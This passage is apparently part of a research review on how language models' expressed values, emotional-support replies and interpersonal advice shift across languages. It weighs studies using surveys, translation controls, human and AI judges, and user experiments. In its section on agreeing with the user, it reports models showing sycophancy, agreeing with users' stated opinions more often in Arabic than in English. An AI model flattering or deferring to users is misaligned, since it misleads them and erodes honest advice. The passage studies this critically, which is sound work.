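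In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) combined more of these checks than most studies. They gave five models the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire, in English, Spanish and French. It places a respondent on an economic axis from left (negative) to right and a social axis from libertarian (negative) to authoritarian. They repeated the test with independent machine translations, and with reworded versions in all three languages, made by translating each questionnaire into German and back. The table shows how far some of the models' scores moved when the language changed from English.

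| Model and axis | New language | Official translation | Independent translation | Reworded in both languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, economic | French | +4.8 | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| GPT-3.5, economic | Spanish | +2.1 | +2.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, social | French | −2.4 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2, economic | French | −1.7 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Mistral Large, social | French | −2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, economic | Spanish | 0.0 | +0.6 | −1.5 |

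The choice of translation made little difference. Of the 13 shifts that didn't depend on a few particular statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust under the independent translations. Rewording mattered more, especially for Spanish, where GPT-3.5 no longer moved to the right and four of the five models moved clearly to the left. Before the rewording, only Mistral Large had done so.

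The English version probably caused much of that change. Rewording it moved four models to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, which makes the Spanish answers look further left by comparison. These shifts are as large as many of the differences between languages, so only the largest differences between languages can safely be attributed to more than wording. Answers to a second political questionnaire also varied by language, but often for different models or in different directions.

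*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) used a more direct control. It had a model paraphrase each English question with as few of the original words as possible, then asked the paraphrase under the same conditions as the translations. If English and French answers differ no more than answers to the two English versions, there is no reason to attribute the difference to French. The control is imperfect because paraphrases seldom mean exactly the same thing, as *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out.

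Repeated sampling reduces the effect of chance. Levy Yeyati and colleagues ran each questionnaire four times, and all of the most robust shifts were more than twice as large as their variation between runs. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, recommends dozens of samples. He tested four small models on 143 questions from the World Values Survey, measuring the average squared difference from people's answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Between the countries he compared, the difference ranged from 0.009 for the United States and Britain to 0.069 for Germany and Iran. One Mistral model differed from Americans by 0.022, about as little as another Western country, when it explained its answers and chose its words partly at random, as chatbots normally do. The difference rose to 0.188 when it always chose the most probable next token.

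### Steady answers may still not be values

A model could pass all of these checks and still have nothing that resembles a human value. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows further requirements from economists who survey people about what they would pay for things. For example, different measures of the same value should agree, and stated values should match what people do. A language model has nothing at stake, so the second requirement has no direct equivalent for it.

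Different measures of a model's values agree poorly. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark called STONIC, in which models answered a values questionnaire and also completed everyday situations in their own words. Within the same model, the two sets of results had a median correlation of only 0.04.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, suggest why. They gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Such tests often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. In the figures that Didenko and colleagues cite, people's scores on the two kinds of statement correlated at between −0.69 and −0.82. The models' scores correlated at between 0.61 and 0.81, so models that agreed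 with one kind tended to agree with its opposite. If a questionnaire included only one kind of statement, this tendency would look like a strong and consistent personality.

### The defenders' replies

Defenders of these tests argue that models answer more consistently than critics suggest. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. They compared answers across paraphrases, related questions, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into four languages. Unlike earlier researchers, they found the models relatively consistent.

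Didenko and colleagues argue that the ranking of models can be reliable even if their scores are not. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Average scores changed by more than a fifth of the scale depending on whether the model was acting for a user or judging someone else's behaviour, but the rankings in the two conditions agreed more than chance would predict. Eleven of the models also answered in Russian. Their Russian and English rankings correlated at 0.90 on one axis and 0.79 on the other, and their scores differed by only about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

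This is a reasonable defence of comparisons between models, but it doesn't support a claim that a model is close to Finland, which depends on the actual scores. The rankings may also be stable because some models prefer whichever option comes second. The secular or emancipative option came second in 91.5% of the scenarios that the researchers could classify, and they never reversed the order in the main test, so a model with that preference would rank high in both languages.

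Another reply is that people would fail some of these tests too. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) cites a warning that World Values Survey scores may not be comparable between countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies. That is a fair objection to holding models to a higher standard than people, but if the scores aren't comparable, they are also a less reliable benchmark for the countries that models match worst.

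*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) uses written passages instead of questionnaires. Eleven models wrote about 74,000 passages on 14 political topics in 16 languages. For each model, language and topic, the researchers collected ten passages in favour, ten against and ten intended to be neutral, then measured where the neutral ones fell between the two sides. Differences among prompts within the same language and topic accounted for 88% of the variation. Some of those prompts asked for different genres or aspects of the topic, so not all of this was sensitivity to wording. In the remaining 12%, language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model. Nearly all of the effect of language depended on the topic, so no language consistently favoured one side. The pattern was much the same across models, but they all received the same translated prompts, and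 without a second translation the researchers can't tell whether the languages or the translations produced it.

### Which findings hold up

The lean towards self-expression values has persisted across new models, 30 introductions and repeated sampling, but Nguyen and Ahmad did not reverse the options. In their questions on happiness, trust and petitions, the first option is the self-expression one (being very happy, trusting most people, having signed a petition), so a model that tends to choose first options would appear more Western on the map. This tendency can't explain the whole result, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always gave homosexuality a 10, the last number on its scale. Durmus and colleagues reached much the same conclusions after shuffling the options in a far larger set of questions. The general lean is probably real, but a model's exact position or nearest country is not reliable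 enough to mean much.

Differences by language also persist, though less reliably. When Labat and colleagues used professionally translated questions and tried every order of the answer options, language still affected the answers. The main French shifts persisted under both a new translation and rewording, but the direction and size of a particular shift often changed. The differences may also be small between closely related languages. Weeber and colleagues (2026), cited by Levy Yeyati and colleagues, put 239 political statements to six models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. They found significant differences on only a few issues, such as stronger support for environmental protection in German, Spanish and Italian than in English.

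## Comfort and advice in different languages

People rarely ask a chatbot survey questions such as how important God is in its life, but many tell it that they are unhappy or ask what to do about a boss or a parent. Tests that use such requests avoid one fault of the questionnaires, because the model usually writes an ordinary reply instead of picking an option from a list. But someone has to judge the replies, and do it equally well in every language. The models tested range from 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and all came out before September 2026.

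### One request for comfort in six languages

*Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (Baluta, 2026) tested one assistant, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the 2017 screenshot compared two. Baluta gave Claude 12 prompts, including a request for emotional support, in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. Claude answered each prompt three times in each language during a week in April 2026, for a total of 216 answers. Baluta, who has 12 years' experience testing language skills at the US government's main language school, then compared the answers to five of the prompts in detail.

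In all six languages, the replies to the request for support combined active listening, care not to play the problem down, a direct approach to self-harm, and advice to seek professional help. The replies differed mainly in framing. Italian answers emphasized staying close (*stare vicino*) and thinking the problem through together, while Spanish ones offered *acompañamiento*, or keeping someone company through a difficulty. Baluta had expected more emotional vocabulary in Italian and Spanish than in German, but the answers differed more in how they described the relationship than in how many warm words they used.

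Claude gave the name and number of a service to call, the counselling line Telefonseelsorge, only in German. Baluta connects this with German trust in institutions, but the test can't show that link. Another possible reason is that German is spoken in fewer countries than English or Spanish, which makes the right helpline easier to guess. But that should apply even more to Italian and Romanian, and Claude gave no number in either. Chance may have played a part. If Claude named a helpline in one answer out of ten whatever the language, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 15 answers in the other five languages named one. The number is for Germany, so it may not help someone who writes in German from Vienna or Zurich.

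When Baluta asked in Romanian how to honour an elderly relative who had died, Claude mentioned none of the Orthodox customs a Romanian would expect, such as the memorial service (*parastas*) or the boiled wheat dish served with it (*coliva*). The Romanian answers did put the relative's faith first and advised telling neighbours and former colleagues, while the German answers began with private memories and listed religion among several options. Even so, Baluta thought the Romanian answers read like a translated English template. Claude can presumably explain what a *parastas* is, but it did not use its local knowledge, just as GPT-4o did not when Veselovsky and colleagues asked it about pumpkins.

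Another prompt, which was deliberately vague, began, "They said it would be better if we didn't come", and asked what to do. In German, Claude asked for more information all three times before it would advise. In Italian and Romanian, it went straight to practical suggestions. Baluta writes in one passage that it did the same in Spanish, but in another that the Spanish answers also asked for clarification, after explaining what the message might mean and how to respond. One reader's impressions of three answers are weak evidence for national habits of conversation, particularly when the reader already had expectations about each language.

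Claude's French answers to the 12 prompts were about 30% longer than its German ones (266 words against 205). Some of that gap comes from spelling. German writes "gradient descent" as one word, *Gradientenabstieg*, so a word count understates how much a German answer contains.

### Sympathy in Ukrainian and Japanese

Baluta's languages are all European and have plenty of training text, while Ukrainian has less. *SPLIT* (Chorna, 2026) began with a support chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, whose English and Ukrainian replies seemed to differ in quality. To measure the difference, Chorna assembled 500 messages like those Ukrainians in a crisis might send, with 100 each on stress, panic, loneliness, tension and displacement within the country. GPT-4o wrote the messages in both languages, and a native speaker of Ukrainian checked 75 of them.

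Three models answered every message in both languages, which produced 3,000 replies. A native Ukrainian speaker with excellent English rated 300 of them, chosen at random, on a scale from 1 to 5 for empathy, naturalness, and cultural fit. Cultural fit meant whether the reply took account of the user's language and background.

| Model | Empathy, English | Empathy, Ukrainian | Naturalness, English | Naturalness, Ukrainian | Cultural fit, English | Cultural fit, Ukrainian |
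|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.14 | 3.56 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.54 | 3.74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.44 | 2.72 | 3.56 | 2.70 | 3.70 | 2.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.70 | 2.58 | 3.92 | 2.16 | 3.26 | 2.16 |

Llama's English replies got the highest marks for empathy and naturalness, but its Ukrainian replies got the lowest marks on every measure. Its marks fell most for naturalness, and Chorna describes stiff, academic phrasing, translated clichés and occasional untranslated expressions. That suggests weak Ukrainian more than less sympathetic content, since a distressed person is unlikely to find much sympathy in a reply that sounds badly translated. Gemini's replies were more fluent but relied on polite, scripted reassurance, and its marks fell most for cultural fit.

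DeepSeek did as well in Ukrainian as in English, or slightly better. Chorna suggests that DeepSeek's design may help, because it sends each piece of text to specialised parts of the network. But Gemini, which Chorna says has a similar design, got lower ratings in Ukrainian. A general shortage of Ukrainian text doesn't explain the pattern either, unless DeepSeek's developers found or used more of it than the others did.

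All of these figures come from one person's ratings of about 50 replies per model in each language. If the scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 1 point, the gap between two groups would be uncertain by about 0.4 points either way. DeepSeek's gain of 0.42 in empathy could then be mostly chance, but the other two models' losses are too large for that. More ratings from the same person would narrow the margin but would not show whether other Ukrainians have the same idea of empathy.

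Chorna also had three AI judges (GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 4.5) score the replies. For cultural fit, they scored Gemini 0.72 points higher in Ukrainian than in English and Llama 0.58 points higher, whereas the human rater had scored both more than a point lower in Ukrainian. Across the 300 replies, the judges' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.20 for empathy, 0.15 for naturalness and −0.10 for cultural fit. Because there was only one human rater, we can't tell how much of this disagreement comes from errors by the AI judges. The disagreement matters for research on other languages too, because most of the larger studies of comfort and advice rely on AI judges.

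A reply can also offer sympathy at the wrong moment. Pang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *I Understand How You Feel*, studied emotional validation, or telling people that their feelings make sense. Psychotherapists value it, but it soon sounds hollow when a listener does it after every remark. One of the team's test sets, which includes an English translation, comes from spoken Japanese conversations in which people told emotional stories. In 34% of cases, the next reply validated the speaker's feelings.

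Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 Nano, had to decide at each point whether the next reply should offer validation. The published scores imply that Llama chose validation about 72% of the time in English and 97% in Japanese, and that GPT-4.1 Nano chose it about 53% and 64% of the time. Both models chose it too often in both languages, and more so in Japanese. A model that answers yes 97% of the time barely distinguishes between moments in a Japanese conversation, so a lack of skill seems a likelier cause than any assumption about Japanese manners.

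These conversations resemble what people might say to a voice assistant, but the models worked from text. A full test of a spoken assistant would also have to cover misheard speech and the assistant's tone of voice, which may comfort a sad person more than its words do.

### What the models advise people to do

Advice usually ends in a recommendation, so researchers can count how often the recommendation changes with the language. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) used 600 questions about getting on with other people from an English-language forum, 150 each on work, friends, relationships and family. The questions were machine-translated into 12 other languages, including Korean, Arabic, Turkish and Dutch. Eight models answered them: GPT-5.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6, three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 and two of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6.

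To find out what a model would tell a Korean, a researcher can ask the question in Korean and translate the model's Korean answer. A shortcut is to ask in English and tell the model to answer, in English, as a native Korean speaker would. Researchers often use this instruction, called a native-speaker persona, to imitate the effect of a language. Won and Hu asked whether it produces the same advice as asking in Korean.

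In one example, someone complains that their boyfriend always responds to criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him, in translation, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". With the persona, it suggested "I need you to acknowledge that instead of defending yourself". The persona's Korean was considerably blunter than the model's actual Korean.

The models also had to choose one of three courses of action for each question. Confrontation meant raising the matter directly with the other person or someone in authority. Redirection meant a less direct approach, such as mediation, a compromise or a different way of communicating. Disengagement meant pausing, reducing or avoiding contact.

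| Recommended action | English | Answered in another language | Answered in English with a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Switching from English to another language reduced recommendations of confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, or about one question in twenty. The persona reduced them by 1.8 points, about a third as much. It preserved some of the differences between languages, as models that recommended more confrontation in a particular language often did so under the persona too.

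In their open-ended advice, the models used more friendly and supportive words under the persona, but the advice was less concrete and paid less attention to feelings and relationships. It also gave less help with planning what to say and when, and with anticipating how the other person might react. The gap in practical help was widest for questions about friends and work. Researchers who use personas may therefore conclude that a model is warm towards Koreans, while Koreans who write in Korean get more practical advice.

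Translation could have caused some of this. The Japanese translations were the least faithful, and only 139 of the 600 questions passed a strict check, compared with 463 in Spanish. In most languages, the models recommended confrontation more often under the persona than when they answered in the language itself. When Won and Hu reanalyzed only the questions that passed, the differences in confrontation and redirection kept their direction in all 12 languages. GPT-4o judged the style of the advice, and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on the direction of nearly every overall difference. Both judges read everything in English, so they did not have to be good at 12 languages, but translating the answers may have removed some nuance.

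The shift away from confrontation is an average over 12 languages, so it can't be attributed to any one country's customs. The dilemmas came from an English-language forum, and no Korean or Turkish speakers said which advice they would prefer. Advice in the local language isn't necessarily more authentic. In a 2023 study by Havaldar and colleagues, volunteers rated GPT-4's answers, and Japanese and Chinese speakers preferred its English answers with a country label.

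*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* separates the effects of language and country more clearly. This audit gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas from users in ten countries. In one, an eldest child could take a job abroad, but their ageing parents need regular support. In another, a family has begun planning the user's marriage to someone the user feels nothing for. Two AI judges scored each piece of advice from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

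The most useful comparison kept a sentence such as "I am from India" in the prompt and changed only the language, from English to the main language of the user's country. Claude's advice then moved 0.14 points towards the family and community, while Gemini's moved 0.14 points towards the individual. GPT-5.4's advice also moved towards the individual, by 0.09 points, but this change was not statistically significant.

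If each language simply brought its speakers' culture into a model, all three models should have shifted in the same direction. However, the evidence for the two larger shifts, Claude's and Gemini's, is not conclusive. Testing three models makes a chance result more likely, so a cautious researcher would lower the usual significance threshold of 0.05 to about 0.017. Claude's *p*-value was right at that limit, and Gemini's was 0.034. The judges may also have been harsher on advice in some languages than in others, but that would push both models' scores in the same direction, so it can't explain why they diverged.

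Stating the country had a larger effect on average than changing the language. Adding the country to a prompt in the local language lowered the three models' average score from 3.94 to 3.74. With the country stated, the average was nearly the same in the local language (3.74) as in English (3.71), partly because Claude's and Gemini's scores changed in opposite directions. The average therefore hides the effect of language on individual models.

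The audit's broader conclusion, that the models give more individualistic advice than local opinion would support, requires more caution. The audit compares advice about an arranged marriage with a country's survey answers about divorce, which is a loose match. The survey figures are also hard to believe. Japan's average on divorce is 5.00, which the paper explains as the theoretical maximum of the scale, but every Japanese respondent would have had to give the most permissive answer to produce that average. Perhaps the calculation stretched the averages so that the most extreme countries landed on 1 and 5. In that case the gaps between advice and opinion mean little, including the unusual result for Japan. The comparison between languages doesn't use these figures.

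### Agreeing with the user

An adviser can also fail people by telling them what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. Aldahlawi and colleagues tested three models from 2024 for sycophancy in six languages, using 353 opinions from Twitter about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. Each prompt presented an opinion as a friend's and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. GPT-4o translated the prompts and sorted the answers. The table shows how often each model agreed.

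| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

All three models agreed at least twice as often in Arabic as in English. Aldahlawi and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to reduce sycophancy have worked better in English than in other languages. The Portuguese results don't fit this explanation well, because GPT-4o mini and Gemini agreed less often in Portuguese than in English.

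More agreement doesn't always mean more flattery. Claude agreed more often in Arabic than in English, but it also disagreed more often, 96 times against 14, because it stayed neutral far less. GPT-4o mini's answers look more like flattery, since it agreed with 160 of the Arabic opinions and disagreed with none.

The prompt is a weak test of flattery because the opinion belongs to a friend and the user never endorses it. A model may also agree with a statement about climate change because the statement is true. A stronger test would have one user assert an opinion and another assert its opposite, then check whether the model agreed with both. Neither test measures undeserved praise, such as telling someone that a mediocre poem is wonderful.

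Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. This gap is more likely to come from something in the single set of translated prompts than from culture, since it is hard to think of a difference between Spanish and Portuguese speakers that would explain it.

### Warmth and rigour in real conversations

The researchers in all of these studies chose the requests, whereas Anthropic examined what people had actually asked Claude. Its study, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Anthropic included only conversations in which the user's request called for a subjective judgment. It sampled about 5,000 conversations for each of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) in each of the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

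The team began with 3,307 values from an earlier study of Claude and grouped similar ones by hand until 339 remained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then read each conversation and marked each value as present or absent in Claude's replies. Using the same general kind of statistical technique as the one behind the Inglehart-Welzel map, the team found which values tended to occur together and combined them into four axes.

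On a simplified axis, encouragement might count for +2, positive framing +1, accuracy −2 and transparency −1. A reply with encouragement and positive framing would score 3, and one with accuracy and transparency would score −3. One with encouragement and accuracy would score 0, so a reply in the middle of the axis may have both qualities or neither.

| Axis | What it contrasts | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
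|---|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Doing what the user wants; guarding against harm | Arabic | English |
| Warmth and rigour | Encouraging the user; getting things right | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Explaining fully; doing only what the user asked | English | Arabic |
| Candour and execution | Admitting uncertainty; delivering a polished result | Dutch | Indonesian |

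Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude was more likely to use polite language, joke, and praise the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, it was more likely to challenge assumptions, correct details and ask for evidence. To illustrate what these averages could mean in practice, Anthropic describes two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is. The study did not give Claude the same plan in both languages.

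English and Russian, the two languages in the 2017 screenshot, are at the same end of this axis. Claude's manner in Russian was closer to its manner in English than to its manner in Hindi, and nothing suggests that it is sympathetic in English but stern in Russian. But the averages cover every kind of subjective request, so they don't show how Claude responds to a sad person writing in Russian.

Arabic stands out in this study, as it did in the test of agreement, where Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini both agreed most often in Arabic. Because the two studies used different models, requests and methods, their similar results make it more likely that models defer more to people who write in Arabic.

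#### What the controls can remove

Hindi speakers might use Claude more for personal problems, and Russian speakers more for checking technical arguments. Claude would then seem warmer in Hindi even if it treated the same request identically in both languages. Anthropic therefore adjusted the results statistically, in effect comparing Hindi and Russian conversations that had similar tasks and topics and in which users had expressed similar values.

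These controls are only as accurate as the labels, which Claude also assigned. They also don't account for every difference between users. Indians who write to Claude in Hindi may differ in age, education or profession from those who write in English. Someone who opens with a joke will probably get one back, even if the topic and the listed values are the same. Anthropic names age, profession and region as possible influences that it has not yet examined. Only an experiment with identical requests could rule out such differences, and the existing ones are all far smaller or further from ordinary use.

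The labelling could also introduce bias. If Sonnet 4.6 counts a conventional Hindi courtesy as a sign of warmth, Claude will appear warmer in Hindi than it is. Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand. It also tested the labelling on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, since a conversation should get the same labels in each language. The Decoder reports that the company still does not rule out some remaining bias. Chorna's AI judges, which included an earlier Claude Sonnet, are a reason to take that possibility seriously.

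#### How large the differences are

The four axes capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after the controls. That is far more than the little over 1% that any four axes would capture if the 339 values varied independently. Still, the axes miss most of the differences between Claude's replies, so a language's position on them describes only a small part of how Claude behaves in that language.

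Anthropic reports each model's average position in standard deviations, measured across all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth, and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen conversation with Sonnet would be warmer than one with Opus about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the models did not differ. Opus 4.7 had the largest leanings Anthropic reports for any model, at 0.24 towards caution and 0.23 towards depth. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small relative to the variation between conversations.

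The results for languages are averages, like those figures for models. Many Hindi conversations will have been more rigorous than many Russian ones, so a single user would struggle to notice the tendency.

#### What Anthropic can't explain

Anthropic suspects that uneven training text causes the differences in Claude's responses across languages, but can't yet say which features of the text matter, or how much of the effect comes from pretraining and how much from fine-tuning. Training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with more text, or professional writing may make up an unusually large share of Claude's training text in some languages.

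Some evidence supports the explanation based on the amount of text, since English and Russian both have a great deal of text on the web and both are at the rigorous end. English conversations leaned towards caution, depth and candour, as did those with Opus 4.7. Arabic conversations leaned towards deference, warmth and brevity, as did those with Sonnet 4.6. Perhaps the training that made Opus 4.7 more cautious and exacting has had less effect in Arabic. If so, the gap between English and Arabic should be wider in Opus 4.7 than in Opus 4.6. Anthropic could check this in its existing data.

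Anthropic is equally unsure how much of the variation to correct. Languages have different conversational norms, and a warm reply in Hindi may simply be a polite one. Alternatively, Claude may behave more as Anthropic intended in some languages than in others, giving some users worse service. Claude's constitution, which sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, calls for warmth, caution and honesty but does not specify how they should vary by language. Anthropic says that deciding this would require weighing the views of each language's speakers, and that it does not yet know what they want.

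## Effects on users, and which differences do harm

Anthropic is unsure how much Claude's manner should vary between languages, and researchers know even less about how such variation affects people. Researchers have surveyed how many people turn to chatbots for comfort, and have run a few experiments on how AI suggestions change people's writing and values. They did not, in any of these studies, give people different advice in different languages and then check what people did with it.

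### How many people ask a chatbot for comfort

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 and asked whether they had used a chatbot for emotional support, defined broadly enough to include personal reflection. Overall, 28.9% had. The share was 59.0% in the United Kingdom, 49.0% in Spain, 31.5% in the United States, 29.2% in Italy, 24.6% in Germany, 20.8% in the Netherlands and 20.2% in France.

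These are not reliable national rates. The British sample had only 312 people, who were unusually young and well educated. The samples also differed greatly in size, and the largest came from France and the Netherlands, where few people used chatbots this way, which lowers the overall figure. Giving each country equal weight raises it to about 33%.

Of the users, 49.4% wanted help with stress or anxiety, 30.2% with relationships and 17.6% with loneliness. When Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked users to share their latest request for support, 731 replied, but only 267 of the messages were about wellbeing or relationships. Another 213 were filler or refusals, and many of the rest were about work or physical health. Some people who said they used chatbots for emotional support may therefore have meant something else by that.

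British and American users trusted chatbots more and saw more benefit in them than users in the other five countries. The researchers suggest that English speakers may get a better product. That may explain some of the difference in attitudes, but not why the share of people who had sought support was nearly twice as high in the British sample as in the American one. The survey covered only Western countries and measured perceived benefits, not whether people were better off afterwards.

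### Writing with an American-leaning autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on users, a study of writing by 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived only in their own country. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 randomly chosen Indians and 29 randomly chosen Americans received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the Tab key.

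GPT-4o's suggestions clearly leaned Western. The first food it offered was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the Indian writers ended up choosing the first celebrity it offered.

The researchers turned each essay into an embedding and measured how similar Indian and American essays on the same topic were. The average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the rise came from everyone using the same AI. To measure how far each group had moved towards the other, they compared Indians who had AI with Americans who did not, and then the reverse. AI brought the Indians closer to the Americans' natural style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans closer to the Indians' by 0.12.

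Both effects are small, and the statistical tests make them look more certain than they are. The researchers counted every pair of essays as a separate observation, although each essay appeared in dozens of pairs. AI text also made up 53% of the Indians' essays on average, against 42% for the Americans, so the Indians' writing would probably have shifted more toward the style of the suggestions, whatever that style was.

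In a second, more persuasive test, the team trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the embedding of an essay. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without AI to 83.5% with it, and from 82.9% to 60% for the leave requests alone. Those emails had little reason to mention Indian food or festivals, so the AI must have changed the style as well. But if both groups accepted the same stock phrases, their emails would become harder to tell apart without becoming more American.

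One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who used AI, wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The second description is accurate, but it would fit many other festivals. There is less evidence that the AI's suggestions changed what people chose to write about. Sushi appeared in three of the 36 Indian essays on food written with AI and in none of the 24 written without it, and Christmas was about equally common in both groups.

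#### Who saved more time

AI saved the Indian and American groups about the same share of their time, although the paper's summary says that the Americans gained more in efficiency. With AI, the Indians' average time per task fell by 35%, from 278 seconds to 180, and the Americans' fell by 30%, from 232 to 161. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

The claim depends on another measure, which divides a writer's speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose one person writes 60 words in 150 seconds and accepts two suggestions, which gives 0.4 words a second, or 0.2 per suggestion. A second person writes 60 words in 120 seconds and accepts five, which gives 0.5 words a second but only 0.1 per suggestion. The second person is faster but scores half as much. Indians accepted more suggestions, so this measure would tend to give them lower scores even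 if AI helped them just as much.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians had to correct suggestions more often, changing at least one in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans. Each figure is uncertain by more than four percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that AI made Indian and American writing more alike, but only weak evidence that Indians benefited less from it.

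### Later writing experiments

Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, adapted the experiment for 149 new participants. Indians again relied more on the AI, which supplied 44% of their text and 18% of the Americans'. Because all participants received AI suggestions, the study could not retest whether AI makes the two groups write alike. Participants who first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about values relied on the AI less, taking 24% of their text from it, compared with 36% for those who saw no chart.

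Both experiments were in English, a second language for most Indians. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each write three emails in their own language to an imaginary boss. Participants wrote the first email without AI and the other two with AI drafts, one direct and the other indirect and apologetic. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies and softened requests, per 100 words.

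Without AI, the Japanese writers used more of these markers than the Americans. The direct draft reduced the Japanese writers' use by 3.7 markers per 100 words, while the apologetic draft changed it very little. The Americans used 4.9 more markers per 100 words with the apologetic draft and only 0.5 fewer with the direct one. AI can therefore make Americans sound more Japanese as readily as it can make Japanese writers sound more American.

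Sakai and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a culturally mismatched draft has more influence. A simpler explanation is that people kept most of whatever draft they received. On average, between 87% and 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so an email moved furthest from the writer's own style when the draft was least like it. The researchers had also picked the drafts for maximum contrast. In their preparatory tests, models wrote more indirect emails when prompted in Japanese than in English, so Japanese users who write in Japanese may get drafts that suit them better than the direct draft did.

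Nobody sent these emails, so no boss took offence, and the study did not test whether people later wrote differently without AI.

### Can a chat change what people value?

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether conversations with language models affect users' values themselves in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as an 18-year-old who wants to become a personal trainer but whose stepfather wants him to study law. Before advising on the second of three dilemmas, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

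After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled people with various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. Compared with those who had only read, those who had chatted shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal goals relative to duties to others and tradition. Most of the change came from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

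This effect is modest and brief, and some of it may come from the few extra minutes the chat group spent thinking about the problem. It could still matter to someone who makes a decision right after a chat, but the researchers did not score what participants recommended doing. All the participants were American, so the study can't show whether chatting in Hindi or Arabic has the same effect. To find out, researchers could give bilingual people the same dilemma, assign each a language at random, and ask some months later what they had decided and whether they regretted it.

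### Worse answers in some languages

People can also lose out by getting worse advice. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 general questions on subjects such as health, business and education after looking at what people ask chatbots. They asked five models these questions in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, collecting ten answers to each question in each language. Another model, Cohere's Command A, scored every answer out of 5.

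All five models did best in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese. The low Hindi scores don't seem to come from a bias against Hindi in the judging. When the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English, the answers first written in English still scored higher. They did not report the same check for Swahili or Hebrew.

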